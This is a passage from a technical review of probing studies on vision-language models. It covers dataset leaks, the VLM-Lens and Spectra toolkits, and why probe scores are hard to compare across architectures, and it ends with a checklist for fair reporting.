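| Original | 77.5 |
| Object on a black background | 88.3 |
| Silhouette of the object on the original background | 63.7 |
| Silhouette of the object on a white background | 47.9 |

When only an object's silhouette was visible, including the original background raised accuracy by almost 16 points, so a probe for "boat" may partly detect water. When the object was intact, removing the background raised accuracy, probably because this also removed other objects that could confuse the probe.

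COCO also has outlines of the objects, which allow a separate label for every patch. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) uses these outlines for two probes on the visual tokens. One predicts the kind of object in each patch, and the other predicts whether two patches belong to the same object. The second probe could beat guessing by detecting how far apart the patches are, because neighboring patches often belong to the same object. Matching the same-object and different-object pairs for distance would prevent this.

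*From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) uses similar labels from Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. It probes each patch in the vision encoder, the projector and the language decoder. It picks the training pass that scores best on the validation pictures and reports scores on those same pictures, so the results are probably slightly too high.

### Documents and charts

Kawasaki and colleagues built their yes-or-no questions from four public datasets. Easy-VQA contains simple colored shapes, MJSynth contains single printed words, PubLayNet contains pages with labeled regions, and FigureQA contains charts. These images are good for testing whether a model reads small details and relates parts of a page to one another.

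The word questions may have a serious leak. For questions whose answer is "no", Kawasaki and colleagues used a smaller model's misreadings, such as "Spencerlan" for "Spencerian". If the "yes" questions contain the correct word, a probe could often find the answer without the picture, by checking whether the word in the question is spelled correctly. A text-only classifier could be used to measure how much this helps, and using misreadings that are real words would reduce the problem.

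### Hallucination sets

POPE tests whether a model can tell if a particular object is in a photograph. AMBER also covers objects' attributes and relations. HallusionBench uses optical illusions and edited figures to test whether a model bases its answers on the picture or on patterns learned in training.

On yes-or-no questions, a probe meant to detect errors may only detect that the model is about to answer "yes", as in the tests of omni-modal models. POPE and AMBER also include several questions about each photograph. Kogilathota and colleagues kept the proportions of different kinds of hallucination the same in their training and test sets, but this does not ensure that all questions about one photograph are in the same set.

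*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests whether video models encode that they have enough evidence to answer. Its procedure is better because it keeps all questions about one video on the same side of the split and leaves the scaling, layer and probe unchanged when testing on a new dataset.

Using one model to select the test pictures is another potential problem. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) probes the vision encoders of six models on 83 pictures from POPE and MMVP, all chosen because Qwen3-VL scored low on a measure of visual sensitivity. The pictures therefore test Qwen3-VL's weaknesses, which the other five models may not share.

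The table compares several of the main designs. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the CLEVR design to demonstrate VLM-Lens, a toolkit for extracting hidden states.

| Study | Property | Data | Where the probe reads | Probe | Baseline or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheta and colleagues | Color, material, number, shape, size, yes or no | CLEVR | Average of all tokens at the middle and last layers | Network with 512 hidden units | Shuffled labels |
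| *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* | Parts and connections of diagrams | Generated diagrams, FlowVQA | Each position at every layer | Linear | Guessing |
| Chandhok and colleagues | Count and position | PaintSkills | Encoder, projector and decoder outputs, each averaged | Linear | Shuffled labels, and a text-only model for position |
| Chandhok and colleagues | Breed or species | Stanford Dogs, CUB | Encoder, projector and decoder outputs, each averaged | Linear | Shuffled labels and a text-only model |
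| *UMM-JEPA* | Kind of object in each patch | COCO | Visual tokens at the last layer | Linear | Other models on the same pictures |
| Kawasaki and colleagues | Attributes, words, page structure, charts | Easy-VQA, MJSynth, PubLayNet, FigureQA | Last token and three averages at every layer | Linear | Guessing and the model's answers |
| Kogilathota and colleagues | Whether the answer will be a hallucination | POPE, AMBER, HallusionBench and three others | Encoder average, last visual token and last question token | Network with three hidden layers | Guessing |

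### VLM-Lens

Vision-language models store and name their layers differently, so code that extracts hidden states from one often fails on another. VLM-Lens, released in October 2025, handles these differences for 16 base models and more than 30 variants, including LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, InternVL, Molmo, Pixtral and PaliGemma.

The user writes a short configuration file that names the model, the pictures, the prompt and the layers to record. VLM-Lens then attaches a function called a hook to each of these layers. Whenever a layer produces an output, its hook copies the output into a database along with the prompt, the picture's location and any label. The toolkit removes the hooks afterwards so that they don't affect the next run.

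For the CLEVR experiment, Sheta and colleagues sorted questions into six types by whether the answer was a color, a material, a number, a shape, a size, or yes or no. Many questions require several steps. One asks for the color of a small cylinder made of the same material as a big brown object, so the model has to find the brown object, identify its material and then find the cylinder.

The study tested eight models at the middle and last layers. For each question, it averaged the vectors for all the input tokens. It then trained a network with 512 hidden units to predict the answers from these averages. It used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, and chose among 27 combinations of training settings by cross-validation within the training data. A second probe was trained with the same settings on shuffled labels.

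Sheta and colleagues present the accuracies as a bar chart and describe the main patterns:

| Models | Question types | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | Color | Significantly better than the control at both layers |
| Qwen2-VL 7B and MiniCPM-o | Many of the six | Almost perfect, especially at the last layer |
| Qwen2-VL, MiniCPM-o and InternVL | Material, number and shape | Good, especially at the last layer |
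| BLIP-2 and PaliGemma | Several | Exceptions to the strong results at the last layer |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Most | Only slightly better than the control, though usually by a significant margin |

They conclude that LLaVA-1.5 has "weaker competence" than the leading models. That may be true, but several choices in the experiment could have lowered its score.

### What averaging does to the ranking

LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens make up most of the average across tokens. A 30-token question contributes only 5%, and the last token, where Kawasaki and colleagues usually found the most information about the answer, contributes less than 0.2%. If the image comes before the question, most of the average therefore contains no information about which object the question asks for.

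Other models use fewer visual tokens. At its usual settings, Qwen2-VL represents a CLEVR picture with about 187, and MiniCPM-o uses 64. The same question would make up 14% of the average for Qwen2-VL and 32% for MiniCPM-o. These two models had the best results, and the question has more weight in their averages than in LLaVA-1.5's. This can't fully explain their results, because BLIP-2 uses only 32 visual tokens and was not among the best.

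*Real Images, Worse Judgments* averages the picture's tokens and the text's tokens separately and then takes the mean of the two, which reduces this effect. Reading only the last token avoids averaging.

Testing only two layers can also change the ranking of models. If one model's answers are easiest to decode two-thirds of the way through the network and another's at the end, the comparison favors the second. According to the paper's appendix, the probes read a rescaled hidden state from just after the attention step, so the "last layer" results leave out whatever the final MLP adds.

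The probe is also nonlinear, with about 2.1 million weights in its first layer for an input of 4,096 numbers. It might compute part of the answer itself by combining a description of the scene with the wording of the question.

Comparing a probe with one trained on shuffled labels rules out little, as explained earlier. A probe trained with blank images would be a more useful comparison. The significance tests don't help much either, because even a tiny advantage can be statistically significant if the test set is large enough.

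In a second experiment in the paper, Sheta and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5 color words printed in a different color on a background of a third color, such as "white" in yellow letters on blue. They compared its hidden states with those for ordinary pictures of each color. All three colors were detectable, the background most clearly and the color of the letters least clearly. This gives reason to doubt that LLaVA-1.5 has trouble encoding color. It may instead have struggled with the steps needed to answer the CLEVR questions, or the averaging may have hidden the answers.

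Repeating the CLEVR experiment with linear probes on the last token at every layer would help settle this. The toolkit can already extract the necessary data, and reading more layers doesn't require running the model again. Processing 2,690 COCO examples on one A40 graphics card took 26 minutes for LLaVA-1.5 and 56 minutes for InternVL.

Storage is a bigger constraint if researchers keep the activations for every token. For LLaVA-1.5, storing all 606 tokens at 32 layers for each of 2,690 examples would take about 430 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, compared with 0.7 gigabytes for only the last token.

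### Other toolkits

VLM-Lens can store a model's hidden states but has no built-in way to change them. *Spectra* (Neo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that can do both. The library supports activation patching, ablation, blocking attention between chosen tokens, and the logit lens. It covers fewer models than VLM-Lens, but these include the newer Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL as well as LLaVA-1.5 and SmolVLM.

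Spectra also finds the visual tokens that correspond to a given part of a picture. This is easy to get wrong, because models may crop the picture, merge neighboring patches or, as in SmolVLM, insert markers between rows. A researcher who is off by one position can probe or patch the wrong tokens without noticing.

Neo and colleagues demonstrated the library by asking Qwen3-VL 8B to count objects in 100 photographs. Using the logit lens, they found the model's answer among the visual tokens for 95 photographs, and in 79 of those, it was the most frequent number. But when they stopped the last token from attending to the positions where numbers appeared, only 4 of the 100 answers changed. The information may also have been stored elsewhere, or it may have reached the last token through other words in the question.

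*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026) provides code for following features through a model and testing their effects by steering and patching. NNsight works with many kinds of neural network, but Neo and colleagues report that users have trouble applying it to multimodal models.

Researchers should check that a toolkit supports the exact model they want to study. The VLM-Lens paper counts CogVLM among the toolkit's 16 supported models, but in March 2026 the online guide, *vlm-competence-dev Documentation*, still listed support for it as pending.

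## Can probe scores be compared between architectures?

Suppose a probe identifies the color of a traffic light with 90% accuracy in one model and 85% in another. The first model may encode color more clearly, but its higher score could also come from wider hidden states, more layers to probe or a sharper input image.

Each model needs its own probe, so comparing two models also means comparing two probes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested probes that predict whether an answer is correct. Probes transferred between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.48, no better than chance (0.5).

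### How a model's dimensions affect the score

A linear probe has one weight per hidden-state component for each label, so a probe on a wider hidden state has more weights to adjust. PaliGemma 3B's hidden states have 2,048 components and LLaVA-1.5 7B's have 4,096. Suppose a researcher randomly labels 6,000 pictures "red" or "green". A theorem Thomas Cover proved in 1965 implies that a linear probe can almost always fit such labels perfectly if there are clearly fewer than two pictures per component, and almost never if there are clearly more. LLaVA has about 1.5 pictures per component and PaliGemma about 2.9, so the probe could memorize every label in LLaVA but not in PaliGemma.

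One remedy is to cut all hidden states to the same size. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most, and the researcher keeps the first k of them. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) uses k = 256 for Qwen3-VL 8B and InternVL3.5 8B. But the choice of k can change the ranking. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports these AUROCs for deception probes on text models of four sizes:

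| Model size | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.609 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 4B | 0.661 | 0.963 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 12B | 0.804 | 0.845 | 0.938 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| 27B | 0.672 | 0.819 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

The 12B model ranked first with one PCA component and last with 20 or 50. PCA ignores the labels, so it can discard the property of interest if something else, such as the topic of the text, causes more variation. Using the same number of components for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, and reporting results for several numbers is safer.

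*TriLens* (2026) adds inputs instead of removing them. Its hallucination detector uses three times as many features as the detector it is compared with. As a control, the researchers repeated one kind of feature three times, which gave the probe just as many inputs but no new information.

Hidden states also differ in scale between models. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2026) found that the average length of a projector's output vectors ranged from 294 in InternVL3 8B to 6,628 in LLaVA-OneVision 7B. Many probes are trained with a penalty on large weights. This penalty is harsher for a model whose hidden states have small values, because its probe needs larger weights to produce the same scores. Standardizing each component of the hidden states removes this difference.

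The amount of training data can matter as much as the size of the probe. A learning curve shows the probe's accuracy after training on, say, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 pictures. If the curves for two models cross, neither model is better at every sample size. If the lower curve is still rising at 3,000 pictures, it is too early to conclude that its model is worse.

If researchers pick the best layer by its score on the test pictures, luck also raises the result more for models with more layers. If probes had a true accuracy of 60% at every layer, and their scores on 200 test pictures varied independently between layers, the best of PaliGemma's 18 layers would be expected to score about 66%, and the best of Qwen2.5-VL 72B's 80 layers about 68%.

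Layer numbers don't correspond between models either. Counting from zero, layer 20 is about two-thirds of the way through LLaVA-1.5 7B but only a quarter of the way through Qwen2.5-VL 72B, and PaliGemma has no layer 20. Researchers can compare layers by relative depth, ℓ/(L − 1), where ℓ is the layer number and L is the number of layers. But two models may still do different things at the same relative depth.

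Input resolution limits the detail a model can encode. LLaVA-1.5 resizes pictures to 336 pixels, so a traffic light 16 pixels wide in a 1,344-pixel photograph shrinks to 4 pixels. A model that keeps the full resolution may score higher simply because the light is still discernible in its input. Giving both models a copy of the photograph already reduced to 336 pixels would test this.

Finally, models differ in where the image meets the text. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* used linear probes to recover the coordinates of points in scatter plots. Accuracy was 100% in the vision encoders of all three models, so this test could not rank the encoders. In the language decoders, the results were very different:

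| Model | How the picture enters the decoder | Probe accuracy across the decoder | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | Cross-attention | Jumps after the first cross-attention layer, then rises gradually | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Visual tokens | Drops sharply and does not recover | 55.7 |
| InternVL3 14B | Visual tokens | Stays fairly high | 69.3 |

A comparison at an early decoder layer would therefore be unfair to Llama 3.2. The two models with visual tokens also differ from each other, so the way the picture enters the model can't explain every difference. InternVL3 is larger and receives four extra high-resolution crops of each picture.

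### How two models can swap places

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, give results for text models in which the ranking depends on where the probe reads. They averaged the hidden states of all tokens and trained linear probes on 24 classification tasks. These are the average accuracies for two small models, in percent:

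| Where the probe reads | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the final layer | 55.5 | 56.6 |
| Hidden state at 60% depth | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| Normalized state at 60% depth | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| Best place found | 58.1 | 58.6 |

Llama 3 leads at the final layer but falls behind at 60% depth. It regains the lead if the probe reads the rescaled vector that enters the MLP at that depth.

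Changing the pooling method can have the same effect. Suppose model A processes 600 tokens per question and model B processes 100, and only the last token encodes whether a traffic light is red or green. The averages for red and green lights along the probe's direction are 4 standard deviations apart in A and 3 in B. A probe on the last token, with a cut-off halfway between the averages, is 97.7% accurate in A and 93.3% in B.

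Averaging over N tokens divides the difference between red and green by N. It divides the noise only by √N, if the noise is independent from token to token. The red and green averages are then 4/√600, or 0.16, standard deviations apart in A and 3/√100, or 0.30, in B. Accuracy falls to 53.3% in A and 56.0% in B, so B now scores higher.

If every token contains a weak trace of the color, averaging over tokens raises probe accuracy more in the model with more tokens. Suppose the averages for the two classes are 0.2 standard deviations apart at each token in both models. A probe on any single token is 54% accurate, but a probe on the average of all tokens is 99.3% accurate in A and 84.1% in B. Noise in real models is correlated between tokens, so averaging would raise accuracy less.

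The choice of pooling also affects which layer is best. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) studied 25 text models in *Reading Between the Layers*. The best layer was an early one in 61.1% of runs when they averaged the tokens, but a late one in 66.8% of runs when they read the CLS token.

The probe should also use the same pooling in training and testing. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token, then scored texts by the highest value across all tokens. In every comparison, taking the highest value worked worse than using the last token.

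### Is 60% depth a good rule?

Probing at a fixed depth keeps a model from benefiting from a lucky choice of layer, but it can penalize a model whose information is clearest elsewhere. In a November 2026 study, Odonnat and colleagues looked for a rule for choosing where to probe that would work for many models. They ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations on nine text models and 15 image models, testing the outputs of the modules inside each layer as well as the layer's final output.

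In the text models, the best depth was about 70% for the Qwen3 family and near 50% for Llama 3 and Gemma 3, with an average of 60%. Reading the normalized state at 60% depth raised accuracy by an average of 2.44 points compared with reading the final hidden state. This was 86% of the gain from the best combination of layer and module.

Reading the ordinary hidden state at 60% depth gained only 0.5 points on average, so most of the improvement came from using the normalized state. Normalization brings the tokens' vectors to a similar scale, which may help by keeping a few very long ones from dominating the average. The researchers chose the depth and the module after seeing the results for the same models and tasks, so the 86% is probably a little too high.

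In image models, by contrast, the best place to probe was most often inside the MLP of the final layer, just after its activation function. Probing there gave better results than probing the final hidden state in 63.7% of the 270 combinations of model and data set. But these MLP vectors are generally wider than the hidden state, so some of the improvement may come from the larger probe.

The study did not include vision-language models, and evidence from other work suggests that the 60% figure does not carry over well to them. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) and *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* (2025) measured how well hidden states from different layers worked for retrieval, which means finding the picture or document that matches a query. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the layer where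 a probe could best predict whether an answer was right.

| Models | Task | Best depth |
|---|---|---|
| Nine text models | Text classification | About 50–70% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding 2B and 8B | Document retrieval | About 71% and 78% |
| jina-embeddings-v4 | Document retrieval | Final layer |
| Qwen2-VL 7B and PaliGemma 2 3B | Image and text retrieval | Final layer |
| PaliGemma 3B, Qwen2-VL 7B and LLaVA-1.5 7B | Predicting whether an answer is right | 88%, 93% and final layer |

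Retrieval differs from probing, and the two embedding families were trained to produce useful summaries. In some models the choice of layer hardly matters. Scores for Qwen3-VL-Embedding 2B varied by less than 0.8 points between layers 4 and 28. The best layer can also depend on the concept. Deng and colleagues found that steering worked best at layer 19 for one group of examples and at layer 33 for another. For a multimodal model, 60% depth is worth reporting as a fixed point alongside other depths.

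Another option is to choose the layer without labels. Batra and colleagues developed a score based on geometric properties of each layer's hidden states, such as how many directions the states spread across. In text encoders, the layers selected by this score improved on the final layer by 40% as much as the best layer did.

### The same probe on 13 models

Wang and colleagues applied the same protocol to 13 models from five families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the projector's output for each picture and trained logistic regression to classify the picture into one of 20 categories, using five-fold cross-validation. The data were 1,000 pairs of pictures and unrelated questions, chosen to test whether the projector still encoded an irrelevant picture. It did, with accuracies of 74.4% to 78.5%, compared with 5% for guessing.

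These scores are too close to rank the models with much confidence. An accuracy of 76% on 1,000 examples has a standard deviation of about 1.35 points, so thirteen equally good models with independent errors would span about 4.5 points on average, slightly more than the 4.1 observed. All six Qwen models scored above all seven others, which suggests that their encoders may be slightly better for this task. But similar encoders also tend to make errors on the same pictures, so the choice of test pictures could have raised all six scores together.

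A paired comparison would be more sensitive. Suppose exactly one of the two models' probes is right on 100 of the 1,000 pictures. If the probes are equally good, the difference between their accuracies has a standard deviation of 1 point, compared with 1.9 points for two independent test sets.

The probe scores also had almost no relation to the models' own accuracy on multiple-choice questions with the correct picture. That accuracy ranged from 64.3% to 89.7%, and its correlation with the probe scores across the 13 models was 0.08. LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B and InternVL3 14B both had a probe score of 75.3% but answered 64.3% and 88.0% of the questions correctly. A probe on the projector doesn't measure anything the decoder does afterwards, and recognizing a broad category is easier than answering most questions.

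### Multimodal models and their text-only counterparts

Probe scores are easier to compare when the two models differ only in training. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL with Qwen2.5, and Pixtral 12B with Mistral Nemo. Each multimodal model's decoder started as the paired text model, so the two have the same width and depth.

The researchers gave both members of each pair the same Python code for drawing rectangles and trapeziums. The lines of the shapes were in random order, so the shapes were hard to count without picturing them. At every layer, linear probes on the averaged hidden states predicted how many shapes of each kind, from zero to eight, the code would draw.

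Probe scores were very similar for the multimodal and text-only models, and well above those for a randomly initialized model. The multimodal models were also about as bad as the text-only ones at answering from the code, though they did much better when shown the picture. Learning to process images had evidently not made the shapes easier to decode from text. The result covers only one kind of problem, and averaging over all the code's tokens may have hidden information about individual shapes.

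### Do the fusion labels fit?

Mann and colleagues compared three models that differ in many ways. Their probes predicted whether a model would correctly answer a yes-or-no question about an object in a photograph. Probes on the best layer, chosen on separate validation data, had AUROCs of 0.956 for LLaVA-1.5 7B, 0.738 for PaliGemma 3B and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL 7B. Measures of how sharply each model's attention focused on parts of the picture had AUROCs of about 0.50.

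The researchers describe LLaVA as "late-fusion" and PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL as "early-fusion", and suggest that PaliGemma's lower score reflects earlier integration of the picture. But by the usual definition, the three models belong in the same group, since they all feed visual tokens into the decoder along with the text. PaliGemma has a separate vision encoder and a linear projector, like the original LLaVA, and Wang and colleagues also classify Qwen2-VL as a model with an encoder and a projector.

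The claim that PaliGemma integrates the picture earlier also depends on whether depth is measured by layer number or as a fraction of the model's layers. Mann and colleagues place the peak of integration at layer 14 in PaliGemma and layer 24 in LLaVA. But PaliGemma has 18 layers and LLaVA has 32, so PaliGemma's peak is later in relative depth, at 82% compared with 77%. In Qwen2-VL, the other "early-fusion" model, the peak is at the last layer.

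PaliGemma's lower score might simply be due to chance. The model answered 97% of questions correctly in a separate part of the study. If its accuracy was similar here, it would have made only about six errors on a test set of 200 questions, and an AUROC of 0.738 would have a standard deviation of about 0.12.

The researchers also argue that LLaVA depends on a fragile group of components near its output. Ablating the five components that mattered most to the probe lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 2.0 points. Ablating ten components lowered PaliGemma's accuracy by 0.7 points and had no effect on Qwen2-VL's. However, LLaVA was tested on 200 questions, so 2.0 points is only four answers, and the other two models were tested on just 100 questions each. The three models also differ in size, encoder and training data, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

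### A correlation from five variants

*Cosine Misleads*, from June 2026, examines whether probe scores track task accuracy when the architecture is fixed. It compares five variants of Qwen2.5-VL 3B that generate a few internal vectors, called latents, before answering. Training pushes these latents toward the vectors for the relevant part of the picture. Researchers often judge such latents by their cosine similarity to these targets.

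The probe reads the hidden state from which the model produces its answer and predicts the correct option. The last column gives the model's own accuracy on V\*Bench, a test of finding details in cluttered pictures:

| How the variant was trained | Cosine similarity | Probe accuracy (%) | Answer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.555 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| With added noise | 0.556 | 66.0 | 71.7 |
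| Target removed partway through | 0.464 | 64.9 | 69.6 |
| Latents in two stages | 0.777 | 50.2 | 57.1 |
| Latents in three stages | 0.769 | 48.7 | 57.1 |

Probe accuracy correlated with answer accuracy at r = 0.98, while cosine similarity correlated at −0.94. These correlations are not decisive because the variants form two clusters, with three near 70% and two at 57.1%. Almost any measure that separates the clusters will have a correlation close to 1 or −1.

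Among the three better variants, the correlation with answer accuracy is 0.01 for the probe and 0.73 for cosine similarity. Three variants are too few to support a conclusion, especially since each answer accuracy has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. But they show that the headline correlations come almost entirely from the difference between the clusters. The paper reports that r stays above 0.96 when any one variant is left out, but this is not very reassuring because both clusters remain.

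The probe's success is also unsurprising, because only a linear step separates the hidden state it reads from the answer. The paper's counterargument is that a probe on the latents themselves did not track accuracy (r = 0.20). This shows that the probe's position matters, but not that the probe reveals much more than the answers do. The choice of measure matters too. Usable information at the same position correlated only at 0.58 with answer accuracy, and the variant with the best answers had zero usable information there.

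The evidence against cosine similarity is stronger than the evidence for the probe. The two variants with the highest similarity scored 13 points below the baseline on their answers, which shows that higher similarity doesn't always mean better answers, though not that it generally means worse ones.

Wang and colleagues found a related problem with measures of similarity between a model's visual and text hidden states. When they replaced the visual tokens with random noise, answer accuracy fell by 38 to 50 points, but the median of one common measure, the largest cosine between directions in the two sets of states, rose from 0.705 to 0.830. They attribute much of this to the MLPs, which push both kinds of token toward the same few directions regardless of content.

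### Which models have researchers probed?

Most probing studies use open models from a few families, such as LLaVA, Qwen-VL, InternVL, Gemma and Llama 3.2 Vision, usually with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The largest model in these comparisons is Qwen2.5-VL 72B, but Wang and colleagues trained their probes on its projector output, not its decoder's hidden states. Most studies that probe decoders use models no larger than about 34 billion parameters.

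The strongest open-weight models are much larger. The biggest version of Qwen3-VL, from 2025, has 235 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, a text model from the same year, has about a trillion. The leading open-weight models of late 2026 are probably at least as large. Both 2025 models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces computation. But storing a trillion parameters at 8 bits each still takes about a terabyte of memory, more than many academic groups have on their graphics cards.

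Results from small models may not hold for large ones. In the text models that Odonnat and colleagues tested, the gain from reading the normalized state at 60% depth tended to grow with model size within each family. Probing only the final hidden state may therefore underrate large models more than small ones.

Outsiders cannot probe closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, because the developers release neither the weights nor the hidden states. Developers can probe their own models, as Anthropic does, but outsiders cannot repeat the work or apply the same protocol to a competitor's model.

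### What a fair comparison should report

A study that ranks models by probe score should report at least the following:

- the exact version of each model, the resolution of the pictures it received and the number of visual tokens;
- where the probe reads, including the layer, relative depth, module and token positions, and how the researchers pooled and scaled the hidden states;
- the kind of probe, its number of inputs and its learning curve, with results for several values of k if the researchers used PCA;
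- the score at a depth fixed in advance, and the score at the best layer chosen on separate data;
- the scores of the same probe on a randomly initialized model and with a blank image;
- each model's own accuracy on the same questions;
- a confidence interval for the difference between models, calculated picture by picture.
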